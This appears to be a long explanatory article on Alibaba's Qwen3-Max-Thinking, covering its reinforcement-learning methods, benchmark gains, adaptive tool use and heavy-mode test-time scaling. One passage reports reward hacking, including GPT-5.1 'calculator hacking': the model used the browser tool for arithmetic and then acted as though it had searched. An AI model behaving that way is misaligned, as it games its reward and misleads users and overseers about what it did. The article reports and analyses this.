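Alibaba has not said which reinforcement learning method it used to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its January release post, Alibaba Cloud wrote only that the model had used "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning", without giving an amount. The closest link between the model and GSPO is a July 2025 blog post, published before Qwen3-Max was public. In it, Qwen credited GSPO for gains in its latest Instruct, Coder and Thinking models and described it as the foundation for future work. The team may plausibly have used GSPO or a method derived from it for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but by January 2026 it had other options.

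One was SAPO, a method the team published in November 2025. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay both collapsed early in training in tests on the same 30-billion-parameter base model. It also criticizes GSPO for discarding an entire answer when a few tokens push its ratio over the limit, as might have happened with answer B. SAPO reduces the influence of the unusual tokens gradually and keeps learning from the rest. It stayed stable for longer and reached higher scores, and the team used it to train Qwen3-VL, its family of models that also process images.

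In their December paper, Zheng, Lin and colleagues returned to single-token ratios. They showed that these can approximate a ratio for the whole answer well, provided the old and new versions of the model stay close together. When the team reused a batch for several updates, training was stable only with both clipping and Routing Replay, the technique that GSPO was supposed to make unnecessary. The December experiments did not include GSPO, so they do not directly contradict the July result, but they show that the team had not settled on one training method.

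Researchers have also questioned why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in which researchers kept the clipping of whole answers but stopped using the ratio as a weight in the update. The learning curves with and without this weighting mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that GSPO's benefit comes mainly from ignoring answers that have drifted too far.

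In the December research, the team used the preview, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as three alternative teachers, whose answers gave a small Qwen model its first examples of reasoning. After long reinforcement learning, the three resulting models performed about equally well. If that also holds for larger models, the length and stability of the reinforcement learning matter more than the examples it starts from. Long reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. One update of the 30-billion-parameter model, which is less than a thirtieth the size of Qwen3-Max, took 5 to 6 GPU hours, and the paper's experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

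### What changed between November and January

The best evidence of Alibaba's progress after the preview comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the same tests on both versions. The figures below are from its *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), published three days after the release.

| Measure | Preview, November 2025 | Release, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 32 | 40 |
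| Humanity's Last Exam | 13% | 26% |
| IFBench | 54% | 71% |
| GDPval-AA | 958 | 1170 |
| Tokens written during the index tests | 30 million | 86 million |

The Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis revises it from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Opper lists the same preview at 16.3 on another version. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. GDPval-AA tests office work, such as presentations and analyses, with access to the web and a command line. Its scores are Elo ratings calculated from comparisons between pairs of models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means that judges would prefer the newer version's work about 77 percent of the time.

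These are large gains for less than three months. However, the released model generated nearly three times as many tokens as the preview, and 79 million of its 86 million tokens were for reasoning. At the same price per token, a customer would pay almost three times as much for the output on the same questions. Some of the improvement must come from this longer reasoning, because the Qwen team had already found that the original Qwen3 models scored higher when allowed to reason for longer.

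Extra reasoning probably does not explain all of the improvement. Thinking had barely helped the original Qwen3 models on a test of following instructions, whereas the January release gained 17 points on IFBench. The two tests differ, and a model can use extra reasoning to check its output against the instructions, but a gain of that size looks more like the result of better training. The score on HLE also doubled, a far larger gain than Gemini 3 got there from Google's Deep Think mode, although Gemini 3 started from a much higher score and had less room to improve. Across different models, more tokens do not reliably bring a higher score. GLM-4.7, from another Chinese developer, generated 167 million tokens on the index tests and scored only two points more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

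The effects of training and answer length are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so if longer reasoning produces more of them, the model learns to reason for longer. The July paper on GSPO lists longer answers, more computation and new problems among the factors that kept scores rising. To find out how much the model improved at a given length, a tester would have to limit the January version to the preview's 30 million tokens and rerun the tests. Without that experiment, the fairest reading is that Alibaba both improved the model and made it work longer, and that how much each contributed is unknown.

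### The release of January 26, 2026

Alibaba released the finished model late on a Monday evening, according to Song. In its news announcement, Alibaba Cloud said the OpenAI model in its 19-benchmark comparison was GPT-5.2 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort ("GPT-5.2-Thinking-xhigh"). Alibaba Cloud also highlighted the model's ability to decide when to use search, memory or a code interpreter, and a multi-round procedure that could improve its answers with extra computation.

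Consumers could use the model in Qwen Chat, and developers could access it through Model Studio as qwen3-max-2026-01-23. The date identifies a snapshot, or fixed version, from three days before the release. Fixed versions help anyone checking the claims, because a company can otherwise change a hosted model without changing its name.

The January snapshot also returned to the original Qwen3 design by combining thinking and non-thinking modes, unlike the snapshot of September 23, 2025, according to *Qwen 3 Max Thinking*, a page from Vercel, a cloud company that sells access to the model. The January version could also search the web, extract information from web pages and run code while reasoning.

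Alibaba kept the weights closed, as it had with the earlier Max models. It published no technical report with the release, and its suggested citation links to the blog post. The post leaves out how much computation the reinforcement learning took, how many problems the model trained on and how long its answers could be during training. DeepSeek had been more open about V3.2, comparing the computation used in the later stages of training with that used in pretraining. The "substantial" computation Alibaba reported could be a smaller share than DeepSeek's or one several times larger.

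## January 2026: a model that picks its own tools

Alibaba Cloud gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking three built-in tools: web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and a Python code interpreter. Users of earlier versions had to select a tool by hand before each task. Qwen3-Max-Thinking selects tools itself during the conversation, and may use several or none. Alibaba called this adaptive tool use and presented it as one of the model's two main innovations.

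### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks how many Alibaba shares $25,000 would buy in New York today, and how much money would be left over. The model first reasons that the price changes daily, so it has to look up the current one. It then writes a structured call that names a tool (web search) and gives its input (a query such as "Alibaba share price New York"). The model stops generating until the software has added the search results to its context, the text it works from.

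Suppose the results give a price of $159.84. The model then writes a second call, this time to the code interpreter, with the Python expression divmod(25000, 159.84). The software runs it and adds the output, which is 156 shares with $64.96 left over. The model now has enough information to answer, so it writes an answer instead of another call.

Alibaba Cloud's developer page *Code interpreter* divides this loop into four stages: thinking, running code, processing the result and responding. The second and third stages can repeat as often as the task requires. Tool results take up room in the context. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, the question "What is Alibaba's stock price?" led to 2,004 tokens of input.

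A tool improves only the step it performs. The $159.84 price comes from a sample answer on the search page, where another sample gives $160.40. With the second price, the code interpreter would return 155 shares with equally exact arithmetic. A sample answer on the code interpreter page gives the number of digits in 123 to the power of 21 as 43. The correct count is 44, so the model presumably counted them without running code. The sample is timestamped October 2025, which suggests that an earlier version of the model wrote it.

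### Two stages of training

According to Alibaba Cloud, the team first fine-tuned the model for tool use and then trained it further on "diverse tasks using both rule-based and model-based feedback".

Fine-tuning normally trains a model on finished examples so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. For tool use, these would be conversations with correctly written tool calls and sensible use of the results. A model can learn the format this way, and roughly which questions need a search. But an example written by someone else can't show whether this model needed to search or already knew the answer.

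The second stage appears to be reinforcement learning, with scores from two sources. For rule-based feedback, a program might compare the number of shares with a stored answer or run tests on code. For model-based feedback, another language model grades the answer, which developers need for tasks with no single correct answer, such as summarising the week's news about a company. Alibaba has not described the tasks, explained how it combined the two kinds of feedback, or said whether unnecessary tool calls lowered the score.

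Penalising tool calls makes a big difference to what the model learns. Suppose it can name the capital of Australia correctly 99 percent of the time unaided and 99.5 percent of the time with a search. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.99 without the search and 0.995 with it, so training favours searching. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, searching earns only 0.985, and training favours answering directly. For yesterday's share price, which the model could only guess, searching earns more even with the penalty. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often base the reward on the final outcome alone.

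Both kinds of feedback are open to reward hacking, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes as the reward rising while performance on the intended task falls. A program that checks only the final number gives full marks for a lucky guess or an answer that ignores the search results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists checking only the outcome and using a language model as the judge among the common ways developers build imperfect checkers.

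A grading model can give high marks to an answer that merely looks right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the reward during training on mathematics problems with GPT-4o's assessment of answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two diverged when a fine-tuned model did the grading, but stayed stable with a rule-based checker. GPT-4o was an imperfect reference because it is also a language model. In a separate test, however, simple patterns in the text could fool both fine-tuned and general-purpose graders.

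A bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to do sums in the browser tool and then act as though it had looked something up. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 still did it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses. The behavior was rare, but it shows that a model can learn to call a tool because the call earns a reward, even when the result is useless. Nobody has published a comparable check of Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

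### Automatic in Qwen Chat, optional in the API

Tool selection was fully automatic only in Qwen Chat. Developers using the API had to enable each tool they wanted, and the model then decided whether to call it.

| Tool | What it does | Qwen Chat | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds current information on the web | Automatic | Developer switches it on |
| Web extractor | Fetches the text of particular web pages | Not announced as a separate tool | Developer switches it on together with search; thinking mode only |
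| Code interpreter | Writes and runs Python in an isolated environment | Automatic | Developer switches it on; thinking mode only |
| Memory | Recalls details from earlier conversations | Automatic | Not among the built-in tools in the examples |

The memory tool appears to build on Chat Memory, which the Qwen team launched on October 16, 2025. According to Pandaily's *Qwen Launches Chat Memory* (2025), the assistant stores details that users choose and recalls them in later conversations. A developer who wants something similar through the API would have to store the details separately and add them to each request.

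Developers also choose a search strategy. With "agent", the system searches and reads over several rounds before it answers. "agent_max" adds the web extractor and requires thinking mode. Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor*, last updated the day after the model's release, recommends using the code interpreter alongside the extractor. Each search call carries a fee, and the text it retrieves counts as input tokens, which adds to the cost.

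A later version of Alibaba Cloud's *Web search* describes forced_search, an option for applications that always need fresh information. This option does not work with the two agent strategies, which were the only ones available to international customers using the January snapshot. Those customers could enable search and ask for it in the prompt, but they had no setting that guaranteed the model would search.

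The model's work was also harder to check through some interfaces than others. Alibaba's own interface, DashScope, could return the search sources and the code, while the Chat Completions interface, which follows OpenAI's format, returned neither.

Little of this was new to developers. The November 2025 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter* already listed the tool as available for the Qwen3-Max preview, with the same switch. The web extractor was a more substantial addition, and at first it worked only with the January snapshot. The other changes were the automatic choice of tools in Qwen Chat and any improvement in the model's judgement from the extra training.

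### Does search reduce hallucinations?

Alibaba Cloud wrote that the search and memory tools "effectively mitigate hallucinations" (plausible statements that are false or unsupported). It gave no error rate with or without the tools. VentureBeat repeated the claim, also without a measurement.

Research on rival models suggests that web search helps a lot but leaves many errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge checked whether the sources existed and supported the claims, reading the full text where necessary. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions instead. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, first without web search and then with it.

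| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Claude on programming. The questions are deliberately hard, so the rates would be much lower in everyday use.

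Search reduced invented references much more than it reduced claims that real references did not support. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, while the share with content that the source did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to PDFs of research papers, which the models could not open from the links they found. Alibaba's web extractor might reduce such errors because it lets the model read a page in full, but Alibaba has not published a test of it.

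Fan and colleagues did not test any Qwen model. The nearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the smaller open model. They put together 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer, and let the models search a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. With search, the Qwen model's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 62.2 to 72.8 percent. The share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly admitted uncertainty or asked for clarification fell from 53.3 to 51.2 percent.

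That small drop came entirely from ambiguous questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The model's success rate on these fell from 31.9 to 23.7 percent, perhaps because a search always turns up something that looks like an answer. Search slightly improved its results on questions about the future and on those with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Across all nine models in the comparison, the average success rate on unanswerable questions fell more, from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

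Alibaba's claim about search is therefore plausible, at least for questions that have an answer somewhere on the web, though it is unknown how much search helps Qwen3-Max-Thinking itself. The claim about memory has much less support. A stored note that the user is allergic to nuts can keep the model from inventing a detail about that user, but it doesn't help the model determine whether a court case exists. If the note is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake in every later conversation.

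### Knowing when a tool is unnecessary

These benefits depend on the model calling a tool at the right time, which other models often fail to do. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the available tools was relevant to a question, leading models still called one 19.8 percent of the time on average, and the error rate among open-source models reached 37.5 percent. Alibaba published its model's overall score on BFCL-V4, a tool-use benchmark, but no separate figure for cases where no tool is relevant.

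Small Qwen models have the same weakness. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, since one may be able to do a sum unaided that another can't. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) takes this into account and finds that Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls in 38.2 percent of arithmetic cases. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is far larger and was trained for this decision, so it may well do better. However, in an example on Alibaba Cloud's code interpreter page, the January snapshot runs code to calculate that 12 to the power of 3 is 1,728. A single example written to demonstrate the tool proves little, but an adaptive model should be able to skip this kind of call.

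Telling a model to use its tools less is a crude way to prevent unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them, and that accuracy fell.

A tool can make a model less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2 percent correctly without tools, but 63.5 percent when given a related but unnecessary tool, such as one for looking up astronomical data. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide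 weather information.

The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one point. Paturi and colleagues found that adding one sentence about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but it also led models to skip some calls they should have made. They did not test a Qwen model, so developers who switch on all of Alibaba's tools, as its documentation recommends, would have to run the same comparison themselves.

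## January 2026: how heavy mode uses extra computation

The other innovation Alibaba presented with Qwen3-Max-Thinking is heavy mode, a form of test-time scaling. Test-time scaling means using more computation to answer a question without changing the model's weights. Its simplest form is to let a model reason for longer. Heavy mode instead makes several separate attempts at the question, called trajectories, over several rounds. Each attempt has its own reasoning and tool calls. Alibaba Cloud reported that heavy mode raised the model's scores on five tests, including Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 58.3.

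### Why several attempts help

The usual way to use extra computation is parallel sampling and aggregation. The model answers the same question several times independently, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. A fixed rule or another call to the model then turns the results into one answer. The simplest rule is to choose the most common answer.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 40 percent of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. With five attempts, the right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has a probability of:

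1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.66

If the right answer appears only once, all five answers differ, and a random choice among them is right one time in five. That adds 0.05. The vote is therefore right about 71 percent of the time, even though most single attempts fail. The right answer wins whenever it is more common than any one wrong answer, even without a majority.

Now suppose the model is right just as often, but misreads the problem in the same way whenever it fails. The right answer then needs three of the five votes to win, which happens only 32 percent of the time. That is worse than a single attempt, and more attempts lower the chance further. Over a whole benchmark, voting moves the score towards the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, and can't raise it much above that share.

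Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *PaCoRe*, using a model with 8 billion parameters on the HMMT 2025 mathematics problems. A single attempt scored 75.4 percent. Voting raised the score to 82.3 percent with 4 attempts and 85.9 with 16, but the score fell to 85.1 with 64 and 84.7 with 256, which used 12.4 million tokens per problem. On a different task, predicting an individual user's opinion, Gemini Flash gave an average of only 1.29 different answers in four attempts, according to *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026). In about two-thirds of the cases, none of the four answers was right, so voting could not have helped.

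Voting is also hard to apply to computer programs, because two correct programs seldom match exactly. The model can instead judge its own attempts, but this also has limits. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small models score 128 of their own answers to each question. Repeating the scoring made the rankings more consistent, but the models still scored some wrong answers above right ones. Even the best scoring method's accuracy averaged 14.3 percentage points below the share of questions for which at least one of the 128 answers was right.

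### How Alibaba's method works

Alibaba Cloud wrote that adding parallel trajectories "often yields redundant reasoning". Heavy mode therefore limits their number and uses the saved computation for further rounds. Between rounds, a step Alibaba calls "take-experience" condenses the earlier attempts into key insights. The next round starts from these, so the model can skip what it has worked out and concentrate on what is still uncertain.

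Alibaba published no code, so the following is a reconstruction from its one-paragraph description. The three kinds of notes and the final step are guesses based on similar methods.

```
experience = nothing
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    run N attempts in parallel, each with the question and the experience
    read the attempts and extract:
        conclusions that look settled
        approaches that failed
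        points still in doubt
    experience = these notes, kept short
write the final answer from the question and the experience
```

Suppose the model is asked how many ways a certain floor can be tiled. In the first round, six of eight attempts show that the answer must be even, three are mostly spent on a formula that doesn't apply, and some attempts count mirror images separately while others don't. The notes would record the first two findings and mark the third as open. The model could then use the next eight attempts to work on the mirror images.

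Limiting the attempts per round keeps total token use level. Thirty-two attempts of 30,000 tokens each use 960,000 tokens, whether the model makes them all at once or eight at a time over four rounds. Attempts in the same round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before, so four rounds would take roughly four times as long as one. Alibaba Cloud compared heavy mode with ordinary sampling at "roughly the same token consumption" but gave no times.

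### Why the notes have to be short

Condensing earlier attempts leaves the model more room to reason than showing them in full, though showing them in full would be simpler. Artificial Analysis lists a context window of 256k tokens, or 262,144, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If eight attempts take 30,000 tokens each, they fill 240,000 tokens, or 92 percent of the window, and leave about 22,000 for the question and all further reasoning. If the model condenses each attempt to 1,000 tokens, the eight summaries take up 8,000 and leave about 254,000.

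The assumed length is realistic for hard questions. Hu and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B used about 32,000 tokens per problem on HMMT 2025 and 23,000 on the text questions of HLE. Summaries also reduce the amount of context the model has to process. Across the eight attempts in the next round, the total is 1.92 million tokens with the full attempts and 64,000 with the summaries. After a second round, the full attempts would no longer fit in the context.

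Short notes can also improve the answers. When Hu and colleagues passed complete attempts to the next round, accuracy fell as they added more of them, but it kept rising when they passed on only the conclusions. Even conclusions can be too long for some tasks. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TravelPlanner, where an answer is a whole itinerary. A single attempt passed 0.8 percent of the time. Feeding back complete earlier answers lowered this to zero, while short notes raised it to 34.4 percent.

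### What sampling adds and what experience adds

Alibaba's post gives two scores for each of the five tests, one for parallel sampling with aggregation and one for heavy mode. The standard-mode scores below come from the post's main table of 19 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Standard mode | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode | Added by sampling | Added by experience extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
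| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Heavy mode scores 8.5 points higher than standard mode on HLE with tools. Ordinary sampling, which other developers can apply to their own models, accounts for 6.0 of these points, and Alibaba's own method, experience extraction, accounts for 2.5. Across the five tests, sampling adds an average of 4.1 points and experience extraction 2.6. LiveCodeBench is the only test on which experience extraction adds more than sampling, perhaps because programs are hard to combine by voting.

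The split is approximate because Alibaba did not say that the standard scores used otherwise identical settings. Some of the 6.0 points could come from a longer reasoning limit, a different prompt or a different tool setup. The last column also covers the whole procedure. Heavy mode uses both several rounds and notes, unlike sampling, and Alibaba published no test of several rounds without notes.

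### Could the gains be chance?

A difference of two or three points can easily be luck on a small test. The standard error gives a rough measure of how much luck to expect. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on a test with n questions, it is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

As a rule of thumb, a difference is weak evidence of a real effect unless it is at least about twice its standard error. The table applies this rule to the gain from experience extraction.

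| Benchmark | Questions | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 2.4 | 60 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, complete | 1,055 | 3.4 | 36 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, February to May 2025 only | 131 | 3.4 | 4 or 5 | 3.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.1 |
| HLE with tools | 2,500 | 2.5 | 63 | 1.4 |

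LiveCodeBench has two rows because researchers use the name "v6" for sets of very different sizes. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) used 1,055 problems in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. Buvanesh and colleagues used the 131 that appeared between February and May 2025. Alibaba did not say which set it used. It also wrote only "GPQA", but the score it lists for GPT-5.2 is the one OpenAI reported on the Diamond subset. The HLE figures assume the full exam. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reads only text, so Alibaba may have left out the questions with images, which would make the error slightly larger.

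Only the gain on the complete LiveCodeBench is more than twice its standard error. The formula is somewhat too strict here because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Both methods answered the same questions, so neither could score higher by getting an easier set. All five scores also rose, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if experience extraction made no difference. The average gain of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 0.8, or 1.1 with the small version of LiveCodeBench. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size on any one test is uncertain, and Alibaba chose which five tests to publish.

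### Missing details, and whether anyone could use it

Alibaba did not disclose how many attempts heavy mode runs, how many rounds it takes, how many tokens it uses per question, what its prompts are, or how often the team repeated each test. If each attempt used 30,000 tokens, two rounds of four attempts would take 240,000 tokens per question and eight rounds of sixteen would take 3.84 million, so token use could vary sixteenfold across plausible settings. Alibaba also did not say how its baseline combined the parallel attempts, and a weak method would make experience extraction look better than it is.

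Customers probably could not turn on heavy mode. The release post describes adaptive tool use as "now available" in Qwen Chat but doesn't say this of heavy mode, and its sample API code turns on only thinking. The company's news announcement follows the same pattern, and Vercel's listing mentions thinking and tools but not heavy mode. VentureBeat nevertheless described heavy mode as the "core innovation driving" the model, which could lead readers to think that every user gets it.

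A developer could build a similar loop by calling the API repeatedly, but would have to write the prompts and choose the settings without Alibaba's guidance. The standard column is the relevant one for anyone using the model as sold. The Hugging Face model card for *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a later Alibaba model, also uses Qwen3-Max-Thinking's standard scores for comparison, such as 87.4 on GPQA and 30.2 on HLE.

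### Similar methods in published research

Several groups were working on the same idea at the time. Chai, Tang and colleagues alternated between parallel attempts and aggregation in *SciMaster* (2025) to reach 32.1 percent on HLE with tools. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "heavy thinking" mode in which a summary model reads the results of parallel attempts. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026), the model picks its best attempt in each round, compares the others with it, and adds what went wrong to a growing list.

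Recycling Search Experience, a method from Wang and colleagues, is the closest published match to Alibaba's description. The model first makes 32 attempts at a question. It then reads each attempt and notes intermediate conclusions it treats as verified, along with mistakes and dead ends to avoid. Software discards notes that closely resemble earlier ones and adds the rest to the prompt for the next 32 attempts. After three such rounds the model has made 128 attempts, the same number as in the vote the researchers used for comparison. The results below are percentages for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

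| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote among 128 | Notes, after three rounds | Notes compared with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69.2 | 70.7 | 72.7 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 68.6 | +3.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 50.5 | 56.3 | 60.3 | +4.0 |
| HLE, 100 mathematics questions | 24.0 | 33.4 | 44.8 | +11.4 |

On the first three tests, Alibaba reported gains over sampling of 2.5, 3.4 and 2.0 points. The model in this study was far smaller and had more room to improve, but similar-sized gains from an independent team make Alibaba's figures more believable. The notes column shows the average accuracy of the attempts in the last round, so picking the best of them could raise the score further. Later attempts were also much shorter, falling from 23,000 to 8,400 tokens in one analysis, which fits Alibaba's claim that notes save the model from repeating work.

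Wang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of notes separately. On HMMT 2024, a single attempt scored 57.4 percent. Using only notes on conclusions raised the score to 73.2 percent, using only notes on failures raised it to 73.9, and using both raised it to 74.4. Each kind alone gave most of the benefit, and the two were about equally useful.

*NavRSI* (2026) measured repetition directly in a different setting, in which an AI model repeatedly rewrites the software that controls a navigation agent. When the model had no record of earlier rounds, 52.8 percent of its new rewrites repeated an old one, compared with none when it had written notes.

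Repeated rounds can help even without notes. Venkatraman and colleagues kept a pool of 16 solutions and had a small Qwen model read four at a time and write an improved one, repeating this for ten rounds. On AIME 2025, a single attempt scored 43.9 percent, and one round of merging raised that to 56.5. A vote with the same number of attempts scored 68.3, but ten rounds of merging reached 73.2. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the vote scored slightly higher than repeated merging, at 48.2 percent versus 47.4. The researchers attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting.

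Extra attempts help less with plain factual recall. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), parallel sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on such questions. Where it reduced false answers, it did so mainly because the models declined to answer more often. Alibaba's main table includes three knowledge tests, but the company gave no heavy-mode scores for them.

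Researchers disagree about whether a model needs special training for this kind of procedure. Wang and colleagues used none. Hu and colleagues found that before training, their 8-billion-parameter model tended to ignore the other attempts on programming problems and start from scratch. After they used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine attempts, it scored 94.5 percent on HMMT 2025, up from 75.4 percent for a single attempt before that training. This took about 1.8 million tokens per problem, compared with 48,000 for the single attempt.

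Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the results of repeated merging on four of five tasks, while training that included examples of merging usually raised them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) goes further and trains a model to produce varied attempts, because a model that hasn't been trained to have its answers combined tends to repeat itself. Alibaba has not said whether any of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reinforcement learning prepared it for heavy mode.

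### When early mistakes carry over

Voting works because the attempts are independent, and shared notes make them less so. If the first round wrongly treats a conclusion as settled, every attempt in the second round starts from that error.

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*. In their method, the model writes several drafts, condenses them or selects a few, and uses the result to write better ones. This raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2024 from 76.9 to 86.7 percent. When they deliberately passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy dropped sharply for both models they tested. Accuracy fell more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers take as a sign that o3-mini is worse at checking what it reads.

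The researchers also gave Gemini more drafts and another round on four problems it kept getting wrong. On one problem, 3 of the 32 first drafts were right, and the success rate rose from 7 to 10 runs out of 16. Another problem also had three right drafts, but its rate stayed at 3 out of 16, so having some right drafts was not enough to improve the result. On a third, none of the drafts was right, and the rate fell from 1 out of 16 to 0. The researchers suspect "summary drift", in which the summary gives too much weight to a wrong pattern and later rounds reinforce it, but a drop of one run out of 16 is very weak evidence for that.

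A larger experiment in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested whether reading earlier attempts is better than starting again. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved mathematics problems either after reading four earlier solutions or from scratch. Reading the solutions raised its score from 59.7 to 88.7 percent when at least two of them were right, but lowered it from 27.7 to 15.5 percent when all four were wrong.

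Other people's mathematics in the prompt may distract the model, in addition to giving it mistakes to copy. Farmanfarmaian also showed the model solutions to unrelated problems, and accuracy fell by 16.4 points. Short notes should reduce this distraction. Wang and colleagues' results also point the other way on hard questions, because notes gave their largest gain on the HLE mathematics set, where most first attempts fail. Their model was trained in long reasoning, unlike Farmanfarmaian's, and read extracted notes instead of partial solutions. Either difference could explain the contrast.

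Limiting the number of attempts may help keep repeated merging accurate, though Alibaba didn't mention this reason. Buvanesh and colleagues found that repeated merging could become less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because a bad solution that survives one round can affect later rounds. Having the model score the candidates reversed the decline and improved results on programming problems by 11 points.

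For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the risk should be greatest on HLE without tools, where standard mode gets about 70 percent of the questions wrong and the first round must often contain no right answer. Heavy mode still scored 2.4 points higher than sampling there, a net gain of 60 questions on the full exam. Alibaba published only the totals, so that gain could mean 60 corrected answers and no new errors, or 200 corrected and 140 newly wrong.

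## January 2026: the 19 benchmarks against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

Alibaba based its claim of parity on a table of 19 benchmarks, which appears in full in Alibaba Cloud's release post. The scores are for standard mode, without the extra computation of heavy mode. In the table below, bold marks the highest score in each row, and a dash means Alibaba listed no score.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
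|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 87.4 | 89.5 | **89.8** | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Answer general knowledge questions from a corrected set | 95.0 | 95.6 | **95.9** | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| C-Eval | Answer exam questions in Chinese | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 | **93.7** |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | **92.4** | 87.0 | 91.9 | 82.4 | 87.4 |
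| HLE | Answer very hard expert questions without tools | 35.5 | 30.8 | **37.5** | 25.1 | 30.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve competitive programming problems | 87.7 | 84.8 | **90.7** | 80.8 | 85.9 |
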